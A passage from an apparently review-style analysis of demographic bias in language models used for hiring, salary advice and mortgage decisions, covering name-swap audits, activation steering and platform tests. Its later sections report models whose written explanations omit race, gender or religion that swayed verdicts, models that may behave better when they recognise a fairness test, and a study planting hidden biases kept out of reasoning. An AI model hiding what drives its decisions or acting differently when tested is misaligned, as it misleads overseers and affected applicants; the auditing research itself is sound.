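The other reason is that cues convey more than identity. Dialect changes grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds length and new topics. OLMo2-7B never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, up to 8%. It seems to have reacted to the language without inferring race. The effect on the user is the same either way, but a developer would need a different remedy.

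These findings concern advice to users rather than verdicts on applicants. A model that suggests different salaries to two users may not score their job applications differently, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about hiring. The lesson for test design still applies, because audits of hiring tools also tend to draw conclusions about a whole group from one cue.

### Pronouns, titles and gendered descriptions

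In hiring, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) combined several identity cues in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They completed each of 2,484 anonymised public résumés in twelve versions, one each for women and men in six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive words. In one example, the applicant was either Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", or Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

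Five models estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

That lean is consistent, but it doesn't mean the man did better every time. The average gap was 0.12 to 0.37 times the standard deviation of the gaps for individual résumés. If those gaps are normally distributed, the female versions had the higher average for 36% to 45% of résumés.

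How much of the lean was a reaction to gender? Keita and colleagues answered this with a second experiment on 300 résumés and four models. They gave some female versions the male-coded descriptions and some male versions the female-coded ones, which separates the two effects. These are the increases in estimated salary, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions:

| Model and role | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
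|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, recruiter | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o mini, senior expert | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

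The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the explicit signs of gender (name, title and pronouns) did so reliably in only four. In those four, the explicit signs accounted for 32% to 59% of the combined gap, but looking only at those cases overstates the importance of gender. Averaged over all eight, the explicit signs added about 0.8% and the descriptions about 1.8%, so the explicit signs account for roughly 30% of the total.

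In six of the eight cases, a woman with male-coded descriptions received a higher average estimate than a man with female-coded ones. Whether this is a fault depends on the words. A recruiter could reasonably treat "technical lead" as evidence of a better-paid job, but paying more for "decisive" than for "empathetic" is harder to defend. Keita and colleagues wrote the descriptions to match stereotypes, so the combined gap applies to men and women who describe themselves in stereotypical ways. The gap for the name, title and pronouns alone is the cleaner estimate of how the models react to gender.

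The comparisons between racial groups are harder to interpret. Asian versions tended to receive the highest estimates and White and Native American versions the lowest. But in a separate check, models identified the intended group in only 8% of the White versions and 48% of the Native American ones, compared with at least 98.5% for the other groups. The ranking may therefore partly reflect whether a model identified someone as belonging to a minority. The affiliations also differed between groups and might have some professional value of their own.

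### Résumés without names

A résumé can still signal identity after an employer removes the names, titles and pronouns. Karvonen and Marks used colleges in place of names and found much of the same gap. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, which seem even less important than colleges.

They worked in Singapore, where the largest groups are Chinese, Malay and Indian, and added Caucasians as a fourth group. For each of 100 job adverts, they had a model write one résumé without details that signal ethnicity or gender, then made 40 versions of it by adding five different sets of these details for each gender in each group. For instance, a Malay applicant might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, and a male applicant might build custom PCs. None of the adverts required a particular language.

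The added details were enough to identify people. Tan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines how many members of a group the model finds with how often its guesses are right, and equals 1 for perfect identification. For Gemini 3 Flash, the scores were:

| Details in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
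| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to reveal ethnicity, while gender became clear gradually from several weak clues. Human volunteers did about as well as the model once they saw all the details. Deleting a single line would not hide gender from the model. An employer could hide ethnicity by deleting the languages, but would lose information that matters for some jobs.

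Next, 18 models compared each of the 40 versions with the original résumé. They could declare a tie, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of presentation. Since the qualifications were identical, every group should have won half of the points. On average, the best group's share was 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst group's. Chinese men usually came first and Indian applicants last. When the models instead scored each résumé alone, Chinese men still had the best average rank, and Malay women had the worst.

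Chance explains some of that 6.5-point gap, because the best and worst of eight groups would differ even if there were no real differences between groups. If each group's share had a random error of 1.5 points, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 4 points. But chance would rank the groups differently for each model, and the 18 models' rankings agreed moderately to strongly. So there is a real pattern, though the typical effect is probably smaller than 6.5 points.

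Something other than ethnicity or gender may still explain the pattern. Each group had only five sets of details, so a few attractive activities could raise a group's results with every model. For example, a robotics club, one of the male activities, may suggest useful skills. Tan and colleagues addressed this by changing only the languages, and the Chinese-associated version still won most often with all four models they tested. This is better evidence, but Mandarin may be useful at work in a mostly Chinese city even when the advert doesn't ask for it.

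Adding the extra section also affected the results more than its contents did. The typical model's average was about 10 points away from an even split, while the best and worst groups were 6.5 points apart. Tonneau and colleagues found something similar with advice. A tester who had only compared a Malay applicant's résumé with the blank original might have mistaken the effect of four additional lines for an effect of ethnicity.

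Scoring each résumé separately did not solve the problem. For each group, Tan and colleagues measured the share of jobs for which at least one of the group's versions reached the top score. All 41 résumés deserved the same score, so the share should have been 100%, but it averaged about 30%. The measure is very strict, since a version one point out of 100 below the top does not count, but a strict employer's shortlist would work in much the same way.

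Asking the models to explain their verdicts didn't narrow the gaps between groups either. The average gap between the groups that did best and worst rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the separate scores. Some models improved and others got worse, and the changes weren't consistent enough across models to be statistically significant. The study gives no reason to expect explanations to make a model fairer, but it doesn't establish that they make it less fair.

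The models favoured the ethnic majority in Singapore, and in the separate scores they ranked men above women in every ethnic group. Most recent American results show the opposite pattern, so an employer in one country can't rely on an audit from another.

### Gender in résumés that a model wrote

Applicants now often use a model to write résumés that another model then screens. *Automating inequality?*, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), covered both the writing and the screening. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations (60 per model and occupation), and the researchers randomly assigned each applicant's gender. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении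 зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, so they were far more capable than most of those in Keita and colleagues' experiment.

The models more often described women as friendly and willing to take on extra duties. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81% of the time. An AI-written résumé can therefore reveal an applicant's gender even without a name, through traits the applicant may never have mentioned.

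In an earlier experiment, which Stanford University (2025) says appeared in *Nature*, ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 résumés for each gender and made the women younger and less experienced, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. ChatGPT then gave the women's résumés lower scores. The lower scores may reflect the lesser experience on those résumés rather than a second bias.

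The PNAS study did find bias in the scoring itself. Antipov reports that the models could score the same document differently when its stated gender changed. The wording of the résumés also affected the scores. An applicant could therefore be disadvantaged both when a model writes her résumé and when a model scores it.

Whether women or men scored higher depended on the occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80% are. The two effects nearly cancelled out across all 98 occupations. In a simulated selection for the male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening, because the cut-off again turned a small difference in scores into a larger difference in outcomes.

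Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, comments in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a model may look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He also thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It may explain some of the contradictions, since the average depends on which occupations a study includes. But occupation can't be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and Marks used only résumés from information technology, a field with more men than women, and their models favoured women.

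Results for pay are more consistent. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models in the PNAS study recommended paying women 1.6% less on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. That gap falls within Keita and colleagues' range. Most of the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested also offered women less.

Even here, the way the researchers signaled gender affected the results. When they used names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

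Two remedies had limited success. Giving the models more detail about education and experience reduced the differences in how they wrote the résumés, presumably because they had less to invent, but the bias in scoring remained. Carrasco Farré points out that asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. That instruction is too strong to correct a gap of 2.7%, especially since it also raised women's scores in occupations where they already had an advantage.

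### Mortgage applications from two neighbourhoods

In lending, the most detailed test of a cue other than the applicant's name is *Hidden in the Reasons* by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026). They used real applications that US lenders had reported in 2023 under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, all from neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They matched 8,373 applications, each to a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area.

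The model then judged two versions of each application. Both listed the same applicant income, loan amount, debts relative to income, and loan relative to the home's value. They differed only in the two lines that gave the neighbourhood's relative income and its "minority population" as a percentage. The model had to approve or deny the loan and choose the reasons for any denial from a list of nine.

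Agarwal and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five states. Three of the models denied the same applications significantly more often when they came from a minority neighbourhood, in most or all of the 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but 34.0% of the same applications when they came from a White neighbourhood, so its decision must have changed in at least a fifth of those pairs. Mistral-7B's average gap was only 0.6 points.

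These figures come only from applications that a lender had turned down, so the sample contains none of the strong applicants whom lenders approve. Many of the loans were close calls for the models, and a small shift changes more verdicts in close cases. In the New York example, the neighbourhood shifted the verdict by about 0.53 standard deviations, assuming that risk is normally distributed and the shift is the same for everyone. If the models denied only 5.8% of applications from White neighbourhoods, which was the actual denial rate for non-Hispanic White applicants that year, the same shift would raise the rate to about 15%. The gap would then be about 9 points instead of 20.6, but the denial rate would still have more than doubled.

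The prompt also stated the neighbourhood's minority share. Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a proxy for race, which is accurate because the prompt never mentions the applicant's own race. But since the models were given a line such as "minority population: 80%", the experiment shows how they use that number, not whether they would infer it from an address or a postcode. A lender could remove most of this effect by deleting the line, while an effect that came from the address would be much harder to remove.

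The public data do not include credit scores or savings, so the models had little information beyond the few fields in the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the effect. The incomes of paired neighbourhoods could also differ by up to 10%, and because the models were given those incomes, the difference could have made the gaps larger or smaller.

The researchers also wrapped every prompt in one fixed chat format instead of the format each model was trained on. Chen and Xiao's results suggest that this matters, since Llama-3.1-8B screened résumés much less accurately without its usual chat markers. Larger commercial models, which lenders are more likely to use, might behave quite differently.

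### Different reasons for the same denial

Equal denial rates do not guarantee equal treatment. Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons a model gave for denying applications that it had denied in both versions. A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can also differ when its outputs are equal.

Mistral-7B had almost no gap in its decisions but some of the largest gaps in its reasons. It denied 20.9% of the New York applications whether they came from Hispanic or White neighbourhoods. But it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the denials for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those for White neighbourhoods. "Other" is the least useful reason on the list because an applicant can't dispute it or fix the problem before reapplying. US rules require lenders to state specific reasons for a denial, and an unexplained "other" comes close to breaking them.

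Some of the specific reasons had no basis in the application. A version of Llama further trained on financial text cited credit history in 52.6% of the denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of those for matching White neighbourhoods. The prompt contained no credit history, so both figures should have been close to zero. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the loan was the same size relative to the home's value.

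The models don't seem to have copied these patterns from lenders. Agarwal and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysis that found lenders gave insufficient collateral as a reason less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants. Lenders did give "other" as a reason more often for applicants of colour, as some of the models did. The comparison is loose because the lenders' figures are by the applicant's race and the models' figures are by neighbourhood.

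### Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood

Agarwal and colleagues tried adding three instructions to the prompt. One told the model to obey fair-lending law, and another told it outright to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics. The third gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner. The average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, was:

| Model | No instruction | Obey the law | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as examiner |
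|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama, financial version | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The only large improvement came from telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood, which cut its gap by more than half. But under that instruction, the model began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of the 15 combinations. Telling Qwen to obey the law increased its gap in denials. It also led Qwen to give fewer specific reasons for minority neighbourhoods and to choose "other" more often in all 15 combinations.

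An auditor who tested only the denial rates would have approved the second instruction for Llama-3.1-8B and missed what happened to the reasons. The instructions may work better in each model's own chat format, since the researchers put them in a part of the prompt that the model may not have processed as operator instructions. Still, the result agrees with the PNAS study and with Karvonen and Marks, whose much larger models also showed gaps despite instructions against bias. A lender that could leave a number out has little reason to supply it and then tell the model to ignore it.

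### Tests that state the applicant's race

Agarwal and colleagues describe earlier mortgage experiments that put the applicant's own race in the prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real records by varying race and credit score, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) kept simulated applicants identical except for race and found gaps larger than those in historical lending.

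Stating an applicant's race is clearer than using a name, because the model can hardly miss it. Bowen and colleagues also gave the model a credit score, which Agarwal and colleagues' prompts left out. But a prompt that states race for no apparent reason may look like a test. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran questioned recognised fairness tests even when the only cue was a name, and a newer model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

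Unlike all three of these studies, Vohra and Ravikiran, who signalled race with names, found no significant gap in lending. Newer and larger models may be fairer to borrowers. But the names may also have been too weak a signal, and Agarwal and colleagues' sample of rejected applications made gaps easier to find. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same models the same mortgage applications with a name, a stated race and an address in turn, then ask the models to identify the applicant's race.

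## Evidence from inside the model

A name-swap test compares verdicts, so it can't show whether a model ignores race or uses it in ways that don't change the verdict. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can look at the activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) and change them to see whether the verdict changes.

### Finding a direction and pushing along it

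A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word. To find out how a model represents race, researchers give it pairs of applications that differ only in the name, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,B} - h_{i,W}\right)$$

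Here $h_{i,B}$ and $h_{i,W}$ are the activations at one layer for application $i$ with a Black-associated name and a White-associated name, respectively. Moving an activation along the resulting direction, $\mu$, makes it more similar to those for Black-associated names.

Finding such a direction doesn't mean the model uses it to reach a verdict. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) counts a model as encoding group membership if someone can infer the group from its internal representation more often than by chance. Any model that has learned which names are common in which groups will probably meet that definition, as would a loan officer who knows the same thing but judges applicants fairly.

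Steering tests whether the direction can affect the verdict. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha\mu$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, a consistent change in the model's behaviour when pushed is evidence that the representation causally influences that behaviour.

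### Mortgage applications that differ only in the name

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two researchers at the Bank of England, used steering to study mortgage decisions. They invented 1,500 applications and tested each one under both a Black-associated and a White-associated name. Each application stated a credit score, income, loan amount, loan size relative to the home's value, and county. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers. They allowed only two answers, A for approve and B for deny, and took the one with the higher probability, so the choice involved no randomness.

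The name made very little difference to either the overall approval rates or the individual verdicts. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 0.5 points in favour of Black names to 0.7 points in favour of White names. The verdict differed in 22 pairs, a flip rate of 1.5%, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name.

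The activations did differ. The length of $\mu$ grew from near zero at the first layer to about 1,200 at the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 at the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal and then suppresses it just before answering. But the activations as a whole also get larger. The difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks, so the signal hardly grew in relative terms between those layers.

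The steering test used 100 randomly drawn pairs of applications. The model had approved 32 of these applications under the White name. Pushing the model's activations for those 32 towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24, with a strength of 40, turned almost all of the approvals into denials, while pushing at early or late layers did little.

Tripathy and Buckmann then took the directions from late layers and added them at layer 24. The direction from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They take this as evidence that the late signal is still relevant to the decision and that the late layers have learned not to respond to it. However, the late directions are longer, so the same strength makes a larger change to the model's activations, and that alone might explain why a lower strength was enough.

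The effect was strongly asymmetric. Pushing approved applications with Black names towards the White average changed few verdicts, and so did pushing denied applications in either direction. This rules out the explanation that any large disturbance makes the model deny loans. But the model initially denied 73% of applications, perhaps many by a wide margin, which would make denials harder to reverse than approvals.

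Qwen2.5-14B also treated the two groups alike in its verdicts, but its asymmetry was in the opposite direction, with steering most effective on applications with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering didn't reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave A and B together less than half of its probability, so it was no longer giving a proper answer.

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting directions were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals, so it is unlikely that an arbitrary change of name produces the effect. But a shorter direction multiplied by the same number also makes a smaller change inside the model, so the directions' length, rather than their meaning, could explain why fewer approvals were reversed. A stricter placebo test would scale the same-race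 directions to the length of the original one.

### Capacity or tendency

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that auditing outputs alone is not enough, because a model with fair outputs can still contain a bias that affects decisions once something activates it. They also found that hostile prompting and fine-tuning could each undo the model's equal treatment of the two groups. However, steering may reveal only what a model could do, not what it tends to do.

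Steering at a strength of 1 shifts the activations by as much as an average change of name does, so it is roughly equivalent to the ordinary name-swap test. In that test, the model approved 409 applications under the White name and denied only 12 of them, about 3%, under the Black name. At a strength of 40, the shift is about 40% of the size of the activations, which no applicant's name would cause.

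A very small effect of race could produce both results. Let $M$ be the strength of the model's preference for approval over denial, and suppose that each unit of steering lowers it by a fixed amount $s$:

$$M(\alpha) = M(0) - \alpha s$$

If this formula holds, changing the name reverses an approval only if $M(0)$ is smaller than $s$, while steering at 40 reverses it if $M(0)$ is smaller than $40s$. Tripathy and Buckmann found no significant difference in $M$ between Black and White names, so $s$ must be small if the formula holds. If it doesn't, steering at 40 may have put the model into a state it would never reach by reading an application.

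Steering may also act partly on the answer's letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026) found a direction that distinguished taboo from normal or expected behaviour, with each category assigned to A, B or C. They then reassigned the letters and steered with the same direction. On their main dataset, steering favoured the old letter more than the old meaning under all five new assignments. The result varied by model, and on another dataset steering mostly followed the meaning.

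In the mortgage experiment, the answer "A" always meant approve. Tripathy and Buckmann mention that an earlier version of Gemma, which had not been trained to follow instructions, approved every application, probably because the letter "A" is more common than "B" in its training text. Their steering direction comes from a contrast between names, not between answers, so it is less likely to reflect a preference for a letter. Swapping the letters and steering again would be an easy way to check. Gao, Peng and colleagues also compared their results with those from random directions of the same length, which would have strengthened the mortgage experiment as well.

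Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, came closer to measuring a tendency because they measured the model's activations without altering them. They looked for a direction that represents expertise by subtracting the average activation for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for sentences by self-described experts. They then measured how far along this direction the activations for a person lay when only the person's group changed.

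Steering along the expertise direction affected hiring. Gemma-2-2B accepted 50% of candidates without steering, 75% when steered towards expertise and 25% when steered away from it. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups, but Fuentes and Mueller report that the expertise scores did. The evidence for race and gender is weak, though, because they state in the caption to their main figure on career questions that they observed no significant differences for either.

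Steering results need careful interpretation because a direction can have a large effect on verdicts when researchers push along it, even if the model doesn't normally rely on it in that way. Pushing Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%, yet the candidates it rejected without steering often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

A hidden association could still matter if an ordinary prompt brought it out. Gemma-3 12B, the model in the mortgage experiment, was also among the models that became less even-handed in hiring when Karvonen and Marks added a company description. It then favoured Black candidates, whereas steering it towards the Black average in the mortgage experiment had produced denials. These results are compatible because hiring and lending are different tasks, but the steering result would have been a poor guide to how the model would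 treat Black job applicants.

Internal evidence would be much more useful to an auditor if it could predict such leans in advance. Karvonen and Marks explored this in models that looked fair with plain prompts, searching for internal features related to race or gender that influenced the choice between yes and no. Models with more of these features seemed to show larger gaps under realistic prompts. The researchers drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and could have analysed the data in many ways.

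### Moving activations to the midpoint

Removing a direction is a better test of tendency than adding it. If a model normally relies on its representation of race, taking away the differences along that direction should shrink the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks did this with four open-weight models:

1. They collected activations from short, model-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and averaged them for each group. None of the real résumés went into this step.
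2. They subtracted one average from the other, adjusted for how much each number usually varies, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction $u$.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along $u$ and took the midpoint, $b$.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to that midpoint.

For a single direction, the edit is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $v$ is the original activation and $v \cdot u$ is its position along $u$. Suppose one group averages 6 along this direction and the other averages 2, so that $b$ is 4. An activation at 7 moves down to 4, and an activation at 1 moves up to 4. After the edit, everyone has the same position along $u$, and everything at right angles to it stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and for every part of the text.

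The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting tested, and usually below 1 point. The settings included different company descriptions, a demand for only the top 10% of candidates, and résumés that signalled race through a college instead of a name. The edit adds no exaggerated signal, so it is better evidence than the mortgage experiment that a model's internal representation of race affects its verdicts in normal use.

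The edit had drawbacks. Karvonen and Marks measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and recorded how many candidates each model accepted with the realistic prompt.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
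| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Setting the position along $u$ to the midpoint reduced ability slightly in two models and more in Gemma-3 12B, by 3.7 points. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. For Gemma-3 12B, that can't be the whole explanation. Its race gap was about 10 points, and no model's gender gap exceeded 7. Even if the edit had raised every candidate to the level of the most favoured group, the average would have risen by half of each gap, or about 9 points at most. It rose by 13.5. The edit must therefore have changed how the model judges candidates in some other way. (The higher interview rate doesn't explain the smaller race gap, though. If scores are normally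 distributed, it would have reduced a gap of 10 points only to about 9.)

MMLU doesn't test hiring decisions, so we don't know whether the edited models were better or worse at finding the stronger candidate. A small gap between groups also doesn't guarantee a low flip rate.

Removing a direction may also leave other causes of unequal treatment in place. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tried a similar edit on models that recommend books and films. The edit reduced the internal difference between men and women in all three conditions, but the gender direction was not the only cause of differences in the recommendations. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues that removing demographic information can also create new bias.

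### Steering for counterfactual fairness

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tried to bring a model closer to Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness. The model, TabPFN, has an architecture related to that of language models but makes predictions from tables of data. They used one dataset on urinary tract infections in young children and another on whether defendants would reoffend.

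They made two kinds of counterfactual record. The first changed only the person's race, much as a name-swap test changes only the name. For the second, a language model also changed any details it judged to be influenced by race, which is closer to the full definition. They derived a steering direction from each kind of record in each dataset and tested all four directions on both datasets.

Unfairness was measured as the average change in predicted probability between a person's real record and the counterfactual one. Steering reduced unfairness in seven of the eight tests, by between 1.8 and 15.4 percentage points. In the eighth, where the direction came from changing only the defendants' race, unfairness rose by 16.5 points. Accuracy fell significantly in three tests, by up to 5.5 points. Directions from one dataset mostly worked on the other, which suggests that the model represents race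 similarly in both tasks.

It's less clear that steering removed the influence of race specifically. Steering adds the same fixed direction to both versions of a record, so they stay just as far apart at that layer, whereas the midpoint edit puts both groups in the same place. Any improvement from steering must therefore come from how the rest of the model responds. For instance, strong steering might move all the predictions towards 0 or 1, which would shrink the effect of every feature. Anderson and colleagues could test for this by checking whether steering also weakened the effect of a child's temperature or a defendant's earlier offences.

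The choice of layer raises a similar doubt. They steered at the layer that contributed most to the effect of race, but disabling that layer reduced the effect by only 1.6%.

### Written reasoning

Most employers and lenders can't inspect a commercial model's activations, but they can ask it to explain its verdict. Karvonen and Marks checked whether such explanations reveal bias. For the settings in which three commercial models showed significant gaps, they searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor.

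The standard prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, which left little room to mention every factor. But Claude Sonnet 4 also omitted race and gender from the much longer explanations it wrote for the 63 résumés on which it reversed itself.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such omissions automatically. They used one language model to suggest features of an application that might matter, and a program to create versions with and without each feature. Seven models then judged applications for jobs, loans and university places, and gave their reasoning. A feature counted as an unmentioned bias if its effect on verdicts was significant under McNemar's test and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the verdict changed.

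All seven models had an unmentioned gender bias in at least one of the three tasks, and it always favoured women. All the unmentioned racial biases favoured minority applicants. The effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 percentage points. The search also found features that the researchers had not specified in advance. For example, both Gemma-3 models approved more loans when the application used a formal tone.

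Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4's stated reason for rejecting one was the applicant's debts relative to income, but it approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. As in the résumé example, each explanation sounds reasonable on its own.

Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic details far more often than those of the other models. For one feature related to race, 67.5% of its ordinary responses did so, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The method counts a detail as mentioned even when the response denies that it mattered, as when Grok's responses in loan decisions called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The results may therefore omit some influences that Grok's responses claimed to disregard.

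To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma-3 27B to apply certain biases and keep them out of its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It compares verdicts on matched applications and doesn't require access to the model's activations, so an employer could use it with a commercial model.

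## Observation of hiring tools in use and of human judges

In the experiments described so far, researchers prompted models directly. Employers more often buy a finished product that extracts the text of a CV, has a model score it using a hidden prompt, and sorts applicants by a cut-off score. Tests of such products cover the whole system, and a vendor's records can also cover people applying for real jobs. But observers have little control over what differs between applicants. If a vendor's records show that one group does worse, the cause may be the tool or some other difference between the groups, whereas a name-swap test changes only the name.

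### Identical CVs, different scores

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, conducted using free trials in January and February 2026. For each of two jobs, the campaign group created ten identical adverts and ten candidates with the same CV, and each candidate applied to one advert. It then repeated the test with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job descriptions. It also gave the same scripted answers in 16 automated video interview sessions on Talenteria.

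| Platform and material | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer CV | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 |
| Talenteria, technologist CV | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 |
| Talenteria, technologist CV by ChatGPT | 4.4 out of 10 | 4.57 |
| Talenteria, legal officer interview | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 |
| Manatal, technologist CV by ChatGPT | 55% | 78% |

Manatal was steadier with the human-written technologist CV, giving eight of the ten applications a score of 28%.

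How much this variation matters depends on the cut-off. In a second round, Privacy International set Talenteria's cut-off at 6, and two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below it. In 16 of the 45 possible pairs, one application passes and the other fails, which gives a retest baseline of 36%, though this is a rough estimate from only ten applications. The technologist applications all scored below 6, so the same cut-off would have rejected all of them, however much their scores varied.

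The platform didn't apply the cut-off properly, which a test of the model alone would not have shown. It rejected two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it left three legal officer applications unsorted.

Both platforms scored the ChatGPT CVs higher, even though these contained placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". On Talenteria, the best ChatGPT CV scored 3.67 points higher than the worst human-written one. That comparison exaggerates the typical difference, because identical human-written CVs differed by up to 1.73 points. The ChatGPT CVs also reused wording from the job description, so the platforms may have rewarded matching keywords rather than machine-written prose itself.

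Another of the group's examples is less convincing. Manatal raised a candidate's score from 60% to 70% after the testers added a requirement to know an official United Nations language. The CV listed no languages, but English is an official UN language, and a CV written in English is some evidence that the applicant knows it.

Talenteria replied that it had since moved from a GPT-4 model to GPT-5, changed its scoring and let recruiters override scores. It also releases a new version about once a month, so two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart may be scored by different versions. Manatal did not respond.

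### One résumé, a hundred runs

A larger test of repeatability used an open-source résumé screener from HackerRank, a company known for coding tests. Sullivan's *The HackerRank Open-Source ATS Didn't Have a Bug* reports that Dan Kinsky ran the same résumé through it 100 times and got scores from 66 to 99. (ATS stands for applicant tracking system.) Pinggy's *HackerRank Open-Sourced Its ATS* (2026) says the scores were spread throughout that range.

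With a cut-off of 85, the résumé failed 65% of the time. Two runs would therefore disagree about 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35), close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. If each decision were instead a majority vote over 11 runs, two decisions would still disagree about a quarter of the time.

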